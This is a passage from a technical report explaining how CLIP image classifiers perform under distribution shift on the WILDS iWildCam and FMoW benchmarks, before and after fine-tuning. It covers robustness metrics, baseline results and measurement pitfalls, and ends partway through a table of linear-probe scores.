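# How CLIP models hold up under distribution shift on iWildCam and FMoW, before and after fine-tuning

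## CLIP, fine-tuning and how robustness is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model of images and text that OpenAI released in 2021. It can classify images by comparing each one with short written descriptions of the categories, without any training on those categories. Users can also train it further on their own labelled images, which is called fine-tuning. With or without fine-tuning, the model may face distribution shift, where the images it has to classify differ systematically from those used to train or test it.

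Fine-tuning can lower or raise CLIP's performance under distribution shift, depending on the dataset. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its average accuracy on five shifted variants of ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 68.6%. Fine-tuning raised the scores on shifted data from 15.5 to 39.9 on iWildCam (photographs from automatic wildlife cameras) and from 23.8 to 46.0 on FMoW (satellite images), but it also opened a wide gap between those scores and the scores on cameras and years seen in training.

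*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) also reports a fall in average accuracy under distribution shift for a smaller CLIP model, which supports the ImageNet half of this contrast. In this report, iWildCam and FMoW refer to the versions in WILDS, a collection of datasets for testing models under shifts that arise in practice. Understanding why the results differ requires knowing what CLIP learns before fine-tuning, which of its weights fine-tuning changes, and what each robustness measure compares.

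### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a vector with the same number of entries. The vector for an image is its representation, and its entries are often called features. CLIP scales every vector to length one, so the dot product of two vectors measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is 1 if the vectors coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

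CLIP is trained on images paired with the text that accompanied them online. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million such pairs for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. For each batch of $N$ pairs, CLIP computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives an $N \times N$ table. Training raises the diagonal entries, which belong to true pairs, relative to the other entries, which belong to mismatches.

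Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$, $v_j$ for the vector of text $j$, and $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$ for their scaled similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that CLIP learns along with its other weights; a small $\tau$ magnifies differences between similarities. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].
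$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text, given image $i$ and all $N$ texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image, given text $i$ and all $N$ images. If the model could not tell the candidates apart, both fractions would equal $1/N$ and the loss would be $\log N$. The loss approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1 for every pair.

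*Generative Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the only supervision in this loss is which text came with which image. The loss uses no list of categories, so if a batch contains two photographs of zebras with different captions, it treats the second caption as a wrong answer for the first photograph. The features therefore come to encode whatever helps to tell captions apart, which may be the animal, the snow behind it or the fact that the picture is a drawing. If web captions seldom distinguish two species, the loss does little to make the encoder separate them.

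### From class names to a classifier

Zero-shot CLIP is CLIP used as a classifier with no training on the task. Each category is written as a caption, and CLIP picks the caption that best fits the image. For $k$ classes, the procedure is as follows.

1. Put each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a {class name}". The result is a prompt.
2. Pass each prompt through the text encoder, which gives one vector per class.
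3. Pass the image through the image encoder.
4. Take the dot product of the image vector with each of the $k$ class vectors, and predict the class with the highest score.

Suppose a forest camera photographs an ocelot, and the only two candidate captions are "a photo of an ocelot" and "a photo of an agouti" (a large rodent). With invented similarities of 0.27 and 0.24, respectively, CLIP predicts an ocelot. Dividing these scores by the temperature, say 0.01, gives 27 and 24, which the softmax function, also used in the loss above, converts to probabilities. The ocelot gets $e^{27}/(e^{27}+e^{24})$, or about 95%, and the agouti about 5%.

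If the same ocelot walks past at night and the picture is grey and blurred, the similarities might fall to 0.22 for the ocelot caption and 0.23 for the agouti caption. CLIP predicts the caption with the higher similarity, so it now predicts an agouti, with a probability of about 73%. Setting up this classifier required no labelled photographs of either animal, and adding a third species would mean writing a third prompt.

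The class vectors are the same for every image, so one can compute them once and store them as the columns of a matrix $W_{\text{zero-shot}}$. The scores for an image $x$ are then $g(x)^\top W_{\text{zero-shot}}$, where $g$ is the image encoder. This is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder instead of being learned from labelled images. Because it has this linear form, it is a natural starting point for fine-tuning.

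A zero-shot score can depend on the wording of the prompts as well as on the model. Radford and colleagues give two reasons for using a template instead of the bare class name. Web captions are rarely a single word, so a bare name looks unlike the text that CLIP trained on. A bare name can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. A template can also describe the type of image, and for satellite pictures they used "a satellite photo of a {class name}". Researchers often write several prompts per class and average their vectors. Wortsman and colleagues used the 80 templates published with CLIP for most of their datasets but wrote special ones for iWildCam and FMoW.

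### Linear probes and full fine-tuning

Once labelled images are available, there are two standard ways to use them, and they differ in which weights move. Both work with a model of the form

$$
f(x) = g(x, V)^\top W,
$$

where $V$ stands for all the weights of the image encoder and $W$ for the classification head, a matrix with one column per class. Both choose weights that make the cross-entropy loss small on the labelled images, which is to say weights that give the correct labels a high probability.

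A linear probe keeps $V$ fixed at its pretrained value and trains only $W$. Because the encoder is frozen, each image's representation stays the same, and training changes only how the classifier weighs the features. With vectors of 768 numbers and 100 classes, the probe has 76,800 weights to learn. If the encoder gives ocelots and margays (a smaller spotted cat) nearly the same vector, the probe will struggle to separate them however many labelled examples it gets.

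Full fine-tuning trains $V$ and $W$ together, so the representations can now change and the encoder can learn to represent the two cats differently. It can also learn to recognise the rock in front of one camera, if ocelots often walk past that rock in the training data. The text encoder is usually no longer used at this stage, although *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) includes a comparison that trains both encoders. Like most of the literature, that paper fine-tunes and tests a separate model on each WILDS dataset.

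Wortsman and colleagues start full fine-tuning with the head $W$ set to the zero-shot matrix, multiplied by CLIP's learned temperature factor. Their model is therefore identical to zero-shot CLIP before the first training step, and any later difference in its scores comes from training on the labelled images. The starting point matters less for a linear probe. Its training problem is convex, so there are no suboptimal local minima, and a probe trained to the end reaches the same predictions from any start. A probe that stops early may still depend on its starting point.

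Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging pretrained features because fine-tuning can compensate for poor ones. A fully fine-tuned model may score well because its encoder had useful features from the start or because it learned them from the new labels. A good linear probe score is stronger evidence that the features were already there. This matters for iWildCam and FMoW because their low zero-shot scores could mean that the image vectors lack the relevant information, or only that the vectors for the class names point in the wrong directions.

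### Familiar data, shifted data and the gap between them

Robustness tests use at least two test sets. The in-distribution (ID) set contains new images from the same wildlife cameras, or the same years of satellite imagery, as the fine-tuning data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set contains images from cameras or years absent from the fine-tuning data. The ID-OOD gap is the model's ID score minus its OOD score, in points.

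The term "in-distribution" (ID) is a misnomer for zero-shot CLIP, which has not been trained on images from either the ID or the out-of-distribution (OOD) cameras. Wortsman and colleagues therefore use "reference" and "shifted" distribution instead. ID and OOD are more common, and they are harmless for a zero-shot model as long as they only name the test sets. The gap between ID and OOD performance measures how much a fine-tuned model loses on cameras outside its training set. For a zero-shot model, it measures whether one set of cameras happens to be harder than the other, so a gap near zero is expected if they are about equally hard.

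Zero-shot models should arguably hold up well under shift, because a model cannot exploit a pattern peculiar to one dataset, such as a rock in front of one camera, if it never trained on that dataset. But Radford and colleagues caution that a zero-shot model can still rely on misleading patterns that its pretraining data share with the test data. If nearly all zebras in web photographs stand in open grassland, CLIP may use the grass as a cue, and the cue will work on any test set where zebras stand in grass.

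### Effective robustness

Comparing two models by their OOD scores alone confuses robustness with overall performance. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted set, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores slightly higher on the shifted set even though it drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. That advantage could simply come from being a better classifier overall.

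Their remedy is to ask how a model compares with others of the same standard accuracy. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that one would expect of an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$, estimated from a trend line through many such models. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$
\rho(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)),
$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is accuracy on the reference (ID) set and $\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}$ accuracy on the shifted (OOD) set. A model on the trend line has an effective robustness of zero, whatever its gap. A positive value means that it does better under shift than its ID score would lead one to expect.

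The gap compares one model's scores on two test sets, whereas effective robustness compares the model with others, so the two measures can easily lead to different conclusions. One reason is that the trend line is usually curved when plotted in plain percentages. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the standard form as $\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b$, where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln(x/(1-x))$ and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to the baseline models. If, for illustration, $w = 1$ and $b = -0.8$, the expected gap is 8 points at an ID score of 15%, 19 points at 50%, and 10 points at 90%. The table applies this invented line to four invented models.

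| Model | ID score | OOD score | Gap | Expected OOD score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 31 | 19 | 31 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 37 | 13 | 31 | +6 |
| D | 90 | 76 | 14 | 80 | −4 |

Model A has the smallest gap but no effective robustness. Its gap is small because it is a weak classifier with few points to lose. Models C and D have almost the same gap, yet C does better under shift than its peers and D does worse. Model A is a useful comparison for zero-shot CLIP on iWildCam, which also starts from a low score.

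High effective robustness doesn't guarantee a useful model either, because a training method could lower both scores and still leave the model further above the trend line. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the OOD score after some change to the model minus the OOD score before it. With fine-tuning as the change, relative robustness in the opening example is −4.7 points on the ImageNet variants and +24.4 on iWildCam. Fine-tuning on iWildCam can therefore raise the OOD score and widen the gap at the same time, and neither change shows whether effective robustness has gone up or down.

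Effective robustness is less reliable for comparing models trained on different data. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ranking mostly reversed when the test set was drawn from YFCC. Each group had a low ID score on the other group's data, which lowered the OOD score expected of it and made it seem robust. When Shi and colleagues predicted OOD accuracy from both ID scores together, much of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models disappeared. Their experiments used ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes) and variants of both, so they do not show how large the effect would be on wildlife or satellite images. But the same mismatch exists there, because the baseline models were trained on images from the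 ID cameras or years and zero-shot CLIP was not. Any positive effective robustness for zero-shot CLIP may therefore partly reflect a low ID score due to this lack of training.

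## What iWildCam and FMoW test

iWildCam and FMoW are two of the ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, adapted from existing collections. They kept only datasets on which ordinary models do much worse under shift, and left out several on which the loss was small. Finding some gap on iWildCam or FMoW is therefore no surprise. The useful information is in the size of the gap and in the scores on either side of it.

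Every image in WILDS belongs to a domain, which is a group of images with a common origin. In iWildCam a domain is one camera, and in FMoW it is one year in one region of the world. If $P_d$ is the distribution of images and labels in domain $d$, the training data follow the mixture

$$
P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d ,
$$

where $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the share of domain $d$ in the training data. The test data follow the same formula with different shares. On iWildCam, every OOD test camera has a training share of zero, a setting known as domain generalisation. FMoW is a hybrid. Its later years have a training share of zero, but all five regions appear in both the training and the test data, and the aim is to do well in each of them.

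| Set | iWildCam photographs | iWildCam cameras | FMoW images | FMoW years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 | 243 | 76,863 | before 2013 |
| ID validation | 7,314 | training cameras | 11,483 | before 2013 |
| ID test | 8,154 | training cameras | 11,327 | before 2013 |
| OOD validation | 14,961 | 32 others | 19,915 | 2013 to 2015 |
| OOD test | 42,791 | 48 others | 22,108 | 2016 onwards |

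Researchers use the validation sets to choose settings such as the learning rate, so that the test sets play no part in training.

### Wildlife photographs from unseen cameras

Ecologists leave camera traps in the wild, where heat or motion triggers a short burst of photographs. They want to train a classifier on photographs from existing cameras and use it on photographs from new cameras, and iWildCam simulates that situation. It contains 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 possible labels. About a third of the photographs are labeled "empty" because they show no animal. The next most common labels are the ocellated turkey, with 8%, and the great curassow, another large bird, with 6%. The ten most common labels cover roughly 69% of the photographs.

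Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random to training, OOD validation or OOD testing, and set aside some days of photographs from the training cameras as ID data. They kept all frames from a burst in the same set, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising near-identical frames. They also removed test photographs of species that do not occur in the training set, so the OOD test covers known species in new places. Some papers give other sizes for the ID sets, partly because an earlier version of the dataset had a different ID split. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) includes results for both versions.

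Images from a new camera differ in background, camera angle, vegetation, colour and lighting, and also in the mix of animals. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) counted the labels that occur at each camera. Half of the cameras have fewer than five of the 182 labels, and none has more than 24. The mix also varies over larger areas. *DataS^3* (2025) grouped the WILDS test cameras into geographical clusters with a radius of 100 km and found severe differences in label frequency between clusters.

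Because few species appear at each camera, a classifier that recognises the background can rule out most of the 182 labels without detecting an animal. This helps on the ID test set, which shows the same backgrounds on other days. Koh and colleagues think that models probably overfit to particular species in particular places and that this may explain the drop in performance, but they did not test the explanation directly. If they are right, part of the ID-OOD gap comes from familiar backgrounds inflating the ID score.

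### Satellite images from later years

FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, is a collection of over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018. The task is to sort buildings and pieces of land into 62 categories by function, such as shopping mall, road bridge or educational institution. WILDS uses part of the ordinary colour version and shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels from originals that can be thousands of pixels wide.

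The five sets in the table add up to 141,696 images. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) gives the same number of labelled images. An overview in the original WILDS paper instead lists 523,846, the size of the whole colour collection. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives 118,886, which matches the total without the two ID evaluation sets.

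The five regions are Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. WILDS separates FMoW's OOD data by year, although later papers sometimes describe FMoW as a test on unseen countries or continents. No place in the FMoW training set appears in either the ID or the OOD test set. The iWildCam ID test uses new days at places seen in training, so memorising a particular site helps there but not on the FMoW ID test.

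Between the training years and the test years, people put up new buildings and change old ones. The satellites also change, with a new sensor, WorldView-3, entering service in 2014. Koh and colleagues checked for a sudden drop in accuracy when it was introduced and found none. Accuracy declines gradually over the years, which suggests causes other than that sensor.

Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the other regions. African images also have a different mix of categories, with many more single-unit homes and far fewer recreational facilities. The mix of categories in the dataset as a whole changes much less between the early and late periods.

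### Macro F1 and worst-region accuracy

Accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly. On iWildCam it depends heavily on empty frames and a few common animals, while ecologists often care most about rare and endangered species. Koh and colleagues therefore made macro F1 the main metric. For a single class, let TP be the number of photographs of that class that the model labels correctly, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other photographs to which it wrongly gives that label. The F1 score of the class is

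$$
F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.
$$

A class's F1 score is 1 if the model makes no false positives or false negatives for that class, and 0 if it never identifies the class correctly. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over all classes in the test set, usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, of which 950 are empty, 30 show agoutis and 20 show ocelots. Model A correctly labels 24 of the agoutis and 16 of the ocelots, and labels the other ten animal photographs as empty. It also mislabels five empty photographs as agoutis and five as ocelots. Model B labels every photograph as empty.

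| Class | Photographs | Correct (A) | F1 (A) | Correct (B) | F1 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 950 | 940 | 98.9 | 950 | 97.4 |
| Agouti | 30 | 24 | 81.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ocelot | 20 | 16 | 78.0 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B differ by only three points in accuracy (98% and 95%), but their macro F1 scores are 86.1 and 32.5. Model B would be of little use for monitoring wildlife, which is clear from its macro F1 score but not from its accuracy.

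This sensitivity also makes macro F1 noisy. If a test set has 100 classes and one of them has only two photographs, missing one of the two lowers that class's F1 score from 100 to 67 and macro F1 by a third of a point. A few difficult photographs of rare animals can therefore change the score noticeably. Macro F1 also averages over different classes on the ID and OOD test sets, because a rare species may appear at only one of the two sets of cameras.

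The main metric for FMoW is worst-region accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for each of the five regions. High accuracy in Europe therefore can't offset low accuracy in Africa. The secondary metric is average accuracy over all images.

### What standard training achieves

The WILDS baselines are useful reference points for CLIP because they come from older and smaller image models. Koh and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 for iWildCam and a DenseNet-121 for FMoW, and trained each one further on its dataset. They minimised the average loss on the training images without using the domain labels. This method is called empirical risk minimisation, referred to here as "standard training".

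On iWildCam, standard training gives a macro F1 of 47.0 on the ID test set and 31.0 on the OOD test set. Accuracy falls much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that the models still handle empty frames and common animals fairly well at new cameras and lose most on rarer species. The 4.1-point drop in accuracy may not even be meaningful. The same models score 82.5% on the ID validation set, 6.8 points higher than on the ID test set, although both sets come from the same cameras on different days.

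On FMoW, average accuracy falls from 59.7% on the earlier years to 53.0% on the later ones, and worst-region accuracy falls from 58.3% to 32.3%. On images from 2017, the last year in the data, average accuracy is 48.1%.

| Region | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
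| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |

Africa is one of the two easiest regions on images from before 2013 but by far the hardest on images from 2016 onwards. A shortage of training images cannot be the whole reason, because Oceania also has few and still has the highest OOD score. A fixed difference between Africa and other regions cannot be the whole reason either, because it would have lowered the African ID score too. Koh and colleagues hypothesize that buildings in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa may be more distinct and may have changed faster.

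The WILDS paper also tested three algorithms designed to make models more robust. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features if the best linear classifier on them differs between domains. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss. The domains were cameras for iWildCam and years for FMoW.

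| Training method | iWildCam macro F1, ID | iWildCam macro F1, OOD | FMoW worst region, ID | FMoW worst region, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.0 | 31.0 | 58.3 | 32.3 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 55.0 | 31.7 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 57.8 | 30.8 |

Koh and colleagues conclude that none of the three improved on standard training on iWildCam. CORAL's average OOD score is 1.8 points higher, but that is not much larger than the standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs of standard training, and its ID score is 3.5 points lower. IRM has the smallest gap between ID and OOD scores on iWildCam in the table, at 7.3 points, but it also scores lowest on both test sets.

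Later methods have brought little improvement on iWildCam. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, which takes most of its figures from the public WILDS leaderboard, CORAL is still the only method with a higher OOD macro F1 than standard training. Sagawa and colleagues added 819,120 unlabelled photographs from 3,215 further cameras, without changing the labelled data or the metrics. The methods they tested for learning from unlabelled data brought clear gains on FMoW but not on iWildCam. The fine-tuned CLIP model of Wortsman and colleagues has an OOD score of 39.9, well above all of these iWildCam results.

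### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the test set

Part of the gap may arise simply because the OOD test images are harder. Write $S(A \to B)$ for the score of a model trained on data from $A$ and tested on new data from $B$. The usual ID-OOD gap is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
S(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - S(\text{train} \to \text{test}) ={}& \underbrace{S(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - S(\text{test} \to \text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} \\
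&+ \underbrace{S(\text{test} \to \text{test}) - S(\text{train} \to \text{test})}_{\text{effect of the shift}} .
\end{aligned}
$$

If the unseen cameras happen to stand in dense forest, where animals are hard to make out, even a model trained on photographs from those cameras would score poorly. The accuracy gap between familiar and unseen cameras would then overstate how much the shift hurts accuracy.

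Koh and colleagues call an ID score "train-to-train" when the model is both trained and tested on the training domains. A "test-to-test" score comes from a model trained and tested on the test domains, and comparing it with the OOD score isolates the effect of the shift. A fair test-to-test comparison needs as many labelled training images from the test domains as the official training set contains, and none of the WILDS datasets has enough. iWildCam's OOD test set, for example, is only a third the size of its training set.

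For iWildCam, WILDS reports only the train-to-train comparison. It argues that the sets should be about equally hard because hundreds of cameras were divided among them at random. It predicts that the 16-point gap would remain in a test-to-test comparison because the gap is so large. But it also notes that cameras vary substantially and calls for future work to measure the gap properly.

Koh and colleagues' own results show how much the scores depend on which cameras are drawn. The OOD validation set also consists of unseen cameras drawn at random, and on it the standard models have a macro F1 of 37.4 and an accuracy of 62.7%. Macro F1 is 6.4 points higher than on the OOD test set, and accuracy is 8.9 points lower. They attribute this partly to the mix of classes, since the OOD validation cameras took fewer empty photographs and the two sets do not contain all the same species. If the 32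 validation cameras had been the test set, the gap in macro F1 would have been about 10 points instead of 16. The 10-point figure is slightly too favourable, because the researchers also used the OOD validation set to select the models. A real gap still seems very likely on iWildCam, but its exact size is uncertain by several points.

FMoW allows a better check, which Koh and colleagues call "mixed-to-test". They trained a model on the same number of images as before, but took half of them from 2013 to 2018, and tested it on the usual OOD test set. Its worst-region accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the model trained only on earlier years. Both models were tested on the same images, so the 16.3-point difference must come from the training data. The train-to-train gap in worst-region accuracy is 26.0 points. Some of the remaining 9.7 points may reflect harder test images. Some may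 also arise because the mixed model had to learn both periods from the same total number of images, in which case 16.3 points underestimates the effect of the shift.

Average accuracy on the same OOD images was 57.4% with mixed training and 53.0% without it. The time shift therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points on average and 16 in the worst region.

It is also easy to misread FMoW results by comparing average accuracy on the ID set with worst-region accuracy on the OOD set. For the standard baseline, the difference is 27.4 points. Average accuracy falls by 6.7 points from the earlier to the later years, and accuracy in the worst region is another 20.7 points below the later-year average. The total is close to the 26.0-point drop in worst-region accuracy only because this baseline's average and worst-region accuracy are about equal on the ID set. If a model were already weak in one region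 on the ID set, the mismatched comparison would make that weakness look like a loss of accuracy over time.

Even the like-for-like gap usually compares different regions, because the worst region is usually Europe on the ID set and Africa on the OOD set. The worst-region gap is 26.0 points, while accuracy falls by 36.8 points in Africa and 2.8 in Europe.

### Tuning, random seeds and label errors

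Small choices in training can matter as much as a new algorithm. On FMoW, Irie and colleagues reran standard training and got a worst-region OOD accuracy of 31.4%. Reducing the batch size, the number of images processed before each weight update, from 64 to 20 raised it to 34.4%. With a higher learning rate and more frequent checks for the best version of the model, it reached 34.8%. Fish, an algorithm designed for domain shift, had reached 34.6%. A paper that compares its new method with the original baseline of 32.3% could therefore report a gain that ordinary tuning would have produced.

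However, the better settings also raised worst-region ID accuracy, from 57.0% to 60.9%, so the drop under the shift stayed at about 26 points.

On iWildCam, Irie and colleagues found that the metric used to pick the final version of a model also affects its measured accuracy. Within the same training runs, the version with the best accuracy on the OOD validation set scored 66.6% on that set, while the version with the best macro F1 had an accuracy of 64.1%. On the OOD test set, their accuracies were 68.6% and 69.0%, so the first version's advantage disappeared. The validation cameras differ from the test cameras in much the same way that both differ from the training cameras, so a gain on one group may not carry over to the other.

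Scores also depend on which validation set is used to select models. Koh and colleagues selected their baselines on the OOD validation set. Selecting on the ID validation set changed the iWildCam ID score from 47.0 to 47.2 and the OOD score from 31.0 to 29.8, which widened the gap from 16.0 to 17.4 points. Scores in papers on CLIP may therefore differ by a point or so solely because the models were selected differently.

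Repeated runs give fairly stable results on the main metrics. When Chen and colleagues reran standard training in 2023, they obtained an OOD macro F1 of 30.1 on iWildCam and a worst-region accuracy of 33.0% on FMoW, both within a point of the original figures. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.7 and 1.3 points, respectively. Accuracy on iWildCam varied much more, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Differences of one or two points between methods are therefore weak evidence unless they recur across several experiments. These deviations capture only chance in training, such as the order of the images. They don't include the uncertainty from sampling the test cameras, because every run uses the same 48.

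Label errors limit every iWildCam score. Some ecologists give one label to a whole burst of photographs, though the animal may leave the frame before the burst ends. *TorchQL* (2023), a paper on using written rules to find errors in data, shows a burst in which every frame is labeled "ocelot" although one contains no animal. *Accuracy on the Line* identifies labeling whole bursts as the main source of label errors and uses the output of an automatic animal detector to reduce them.

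Other labels are right but impossible to verify from a single frame. Biologists who cannot identify an animal in one frame look at a clearer frame from the same burst and follow the animal's movement from there, according to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of an earlier set of camera-trap images. The WILDS baselines classify each photograph on its own, so they cannot use the other frames. There seems to be no estimate of the label error rate in iWildCam. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) estimates a rate of up to 5% for a different camera-trap dataset, from the American Southwest.

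Koh and colleagues argue that the ID and OOD data have equal label noise, in which case the noise would lower both scores and leave the gap roughly unchanged. But it may widen the gap. If one camera's ecologist labels every frame of a burst "ocelot", a model can learn to answer "ocelot" for empty frames with that camera's background. Those answers would count as correct on the ID test set, but the association wouldn't help at a new camera.

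## What zero-shot CLIP scores, and why it is low but even

Zero-shot CLIP does poorly on iWildCam and FMoW, but about equally poorly on their ID and OOD test sets. With the ViT-L/14@336px encoder, Wortsman and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 15.1 on iWildCam's ID test set and 15.5 on the OOD one. The same model classifies 76.6% of ImageNet's test images correctly. Koh and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 scores 16 points lower on unseen cameras than on iWildCam's ID test set, but its OOD score of 31.0 is still twice that of zero-shot CLIP.

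Other papers tested smaller CLIP encoders. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* gives scores for ViT-B/16, which splits each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, tested ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 on the OOD sets only. Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, used ViT-B/32, which uses larger squares of 32 by 32 pixels.

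| Encoder | Source | iWildCam macro F1, ID | iWildCam macro F1, OOD | FMoW average, ID | FMoW average, OOD | FMoW worst region, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14@336px | Wortsman and colleagues | 15.1 | 15.5 | 28.0 | – | 23.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Chi and colleagues | – | 1.0 | – | 21.1 | 13.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | – | 18.7 |
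| ViT-B/16 | Chi and colleagues | – | 9.7 | – | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | Vogt-Lowell and colleagues | 4.1 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 17.8 | – |

These scores are all well above chance, except ViT-L/14's macro F1 of 1.0. Random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time on FMoW's 62 categories and would have a macro F1 below 1 on iWildCam.

Only the ViT-B/32 row gives average accuracy on FMoW for both periods, so it is the only like-for-like comparison. Accuracy is 1.5 points higher on the later images. For ViT-L/14@336px, the drop from 28.0 to 23.8 comes from comparing average accuracy with worst-region accuracy, so regional differences could easily explain all of it. In Chi and colleagues' results for ViT-L/14, the worst region is 7.8 points below the average on the same OOD images.

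### One encoder, two sets of scores

The two rows for ViT-B/16 should agree, because both papers used OpenAI's published weights and zero-shot classification involves no training, so no random seed. Yet worst-region accuracy on FMoW is 18.7% in one paper and 14.5% in the other, and OOD macro F1 on iWildCam is 11.0 and 9.7. A mix-up between average and worst-region accuracy can't explain the FMoW difference, because 18.7% is also higher than the 16.3% that Chi and colleagues report as the average over all regions.

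That leaves the prompts, the class names and the image preprocessing (how each photograph is cropped and resized), unless one of the papers contains an error. Neither paper tests which of these matters, but the model scores below 20%, so a difference of 4.2 points means these choices can change the result by more than a fifth.

The macro F1 of 1.0 for ViT-L/14 looks like a misprint, since its reported accuracy on the same photographs is 28.7%. Both figures could be right if nearly all of the model's correct predictions were on empty frames. In either case, the F1 is weak evidence of how well ViT-L/14 recognises animals.

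### Why the two scores are close

Zero-shot CLIP never trained on the ID cameras or years, so it has nothing to lose by leaving them. In the notation used for the WILDS baselines, its gap is

$$
S(\text{web} \to \text{train}) - S(\text{web} \to \text{test}),
$$

where "web" stands for CLIP's pretraining data, and "train" and "test" for the two groups of cameras or years. Both terms are scores on unfamiliar data, provided that few of the test images were among CLIP's 400 million web images, so the gap mainly reflects which test set is harder. On iWildCam, with its random division of cameras, it should be close to zero.

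Zero-shot CLIP therefore gives a rough check on whether the unseen cameras are simply harder, a question WILDS left open. All three encoders tested on both iWildCam sets score 0.4 to 2.5 points higher on the OOD set. This supports Koh and colleagues' view that the shift causes most of their baseline's 16-point gap. On FMoW, ViT-B/32 scores 1.5 points higher on the later years, while the baseline's average accuracy falls by 6.7 points.

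The check is limited because macro F1 averages over different species on the two iWildCam sets, and because images that are easy for an untrained model may be hard for a trained one. The later FMoW years were also in the future for the baseline, whose training data ended in 2012, but not for CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

Zero-shot models do not always score evenly across distributions. Chi and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 on DomainNet, which shows the same 345 categories in six visual styles. The model's accuracy was 82.3% on photographs, 62.5% on sketches, 48.2% on infographics and 14.5% on quick line drawings. As on iWildCam and FMoW, zero-shot CLIP had no fine-tuning data for the test images to differ from, but its scores still varied by 68 points because some styles are much harder for it than others. The even scores on iWildCam and FMoW therefore reflect how WILDS built the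 test sets at least as much as any property of CLIP.

### Little room to fall

A low score also leaves few points to lose, so a small gap could still be a serious loss. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues show how strong this effect is. They trained linear probes on the frozen ViT-B/32 encoder with random fractions of the iWildCam training set and averaged three runs for each fraction.

| Classifier on the ViT-B/32 encoder | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap | OOD as a share of ID |
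|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.1 | 6.6 | −2.5 | 161% |
| Probe, 3% of labels | 19.7 | 15.9 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Probe, 10% of labels | 25.8 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 71% |
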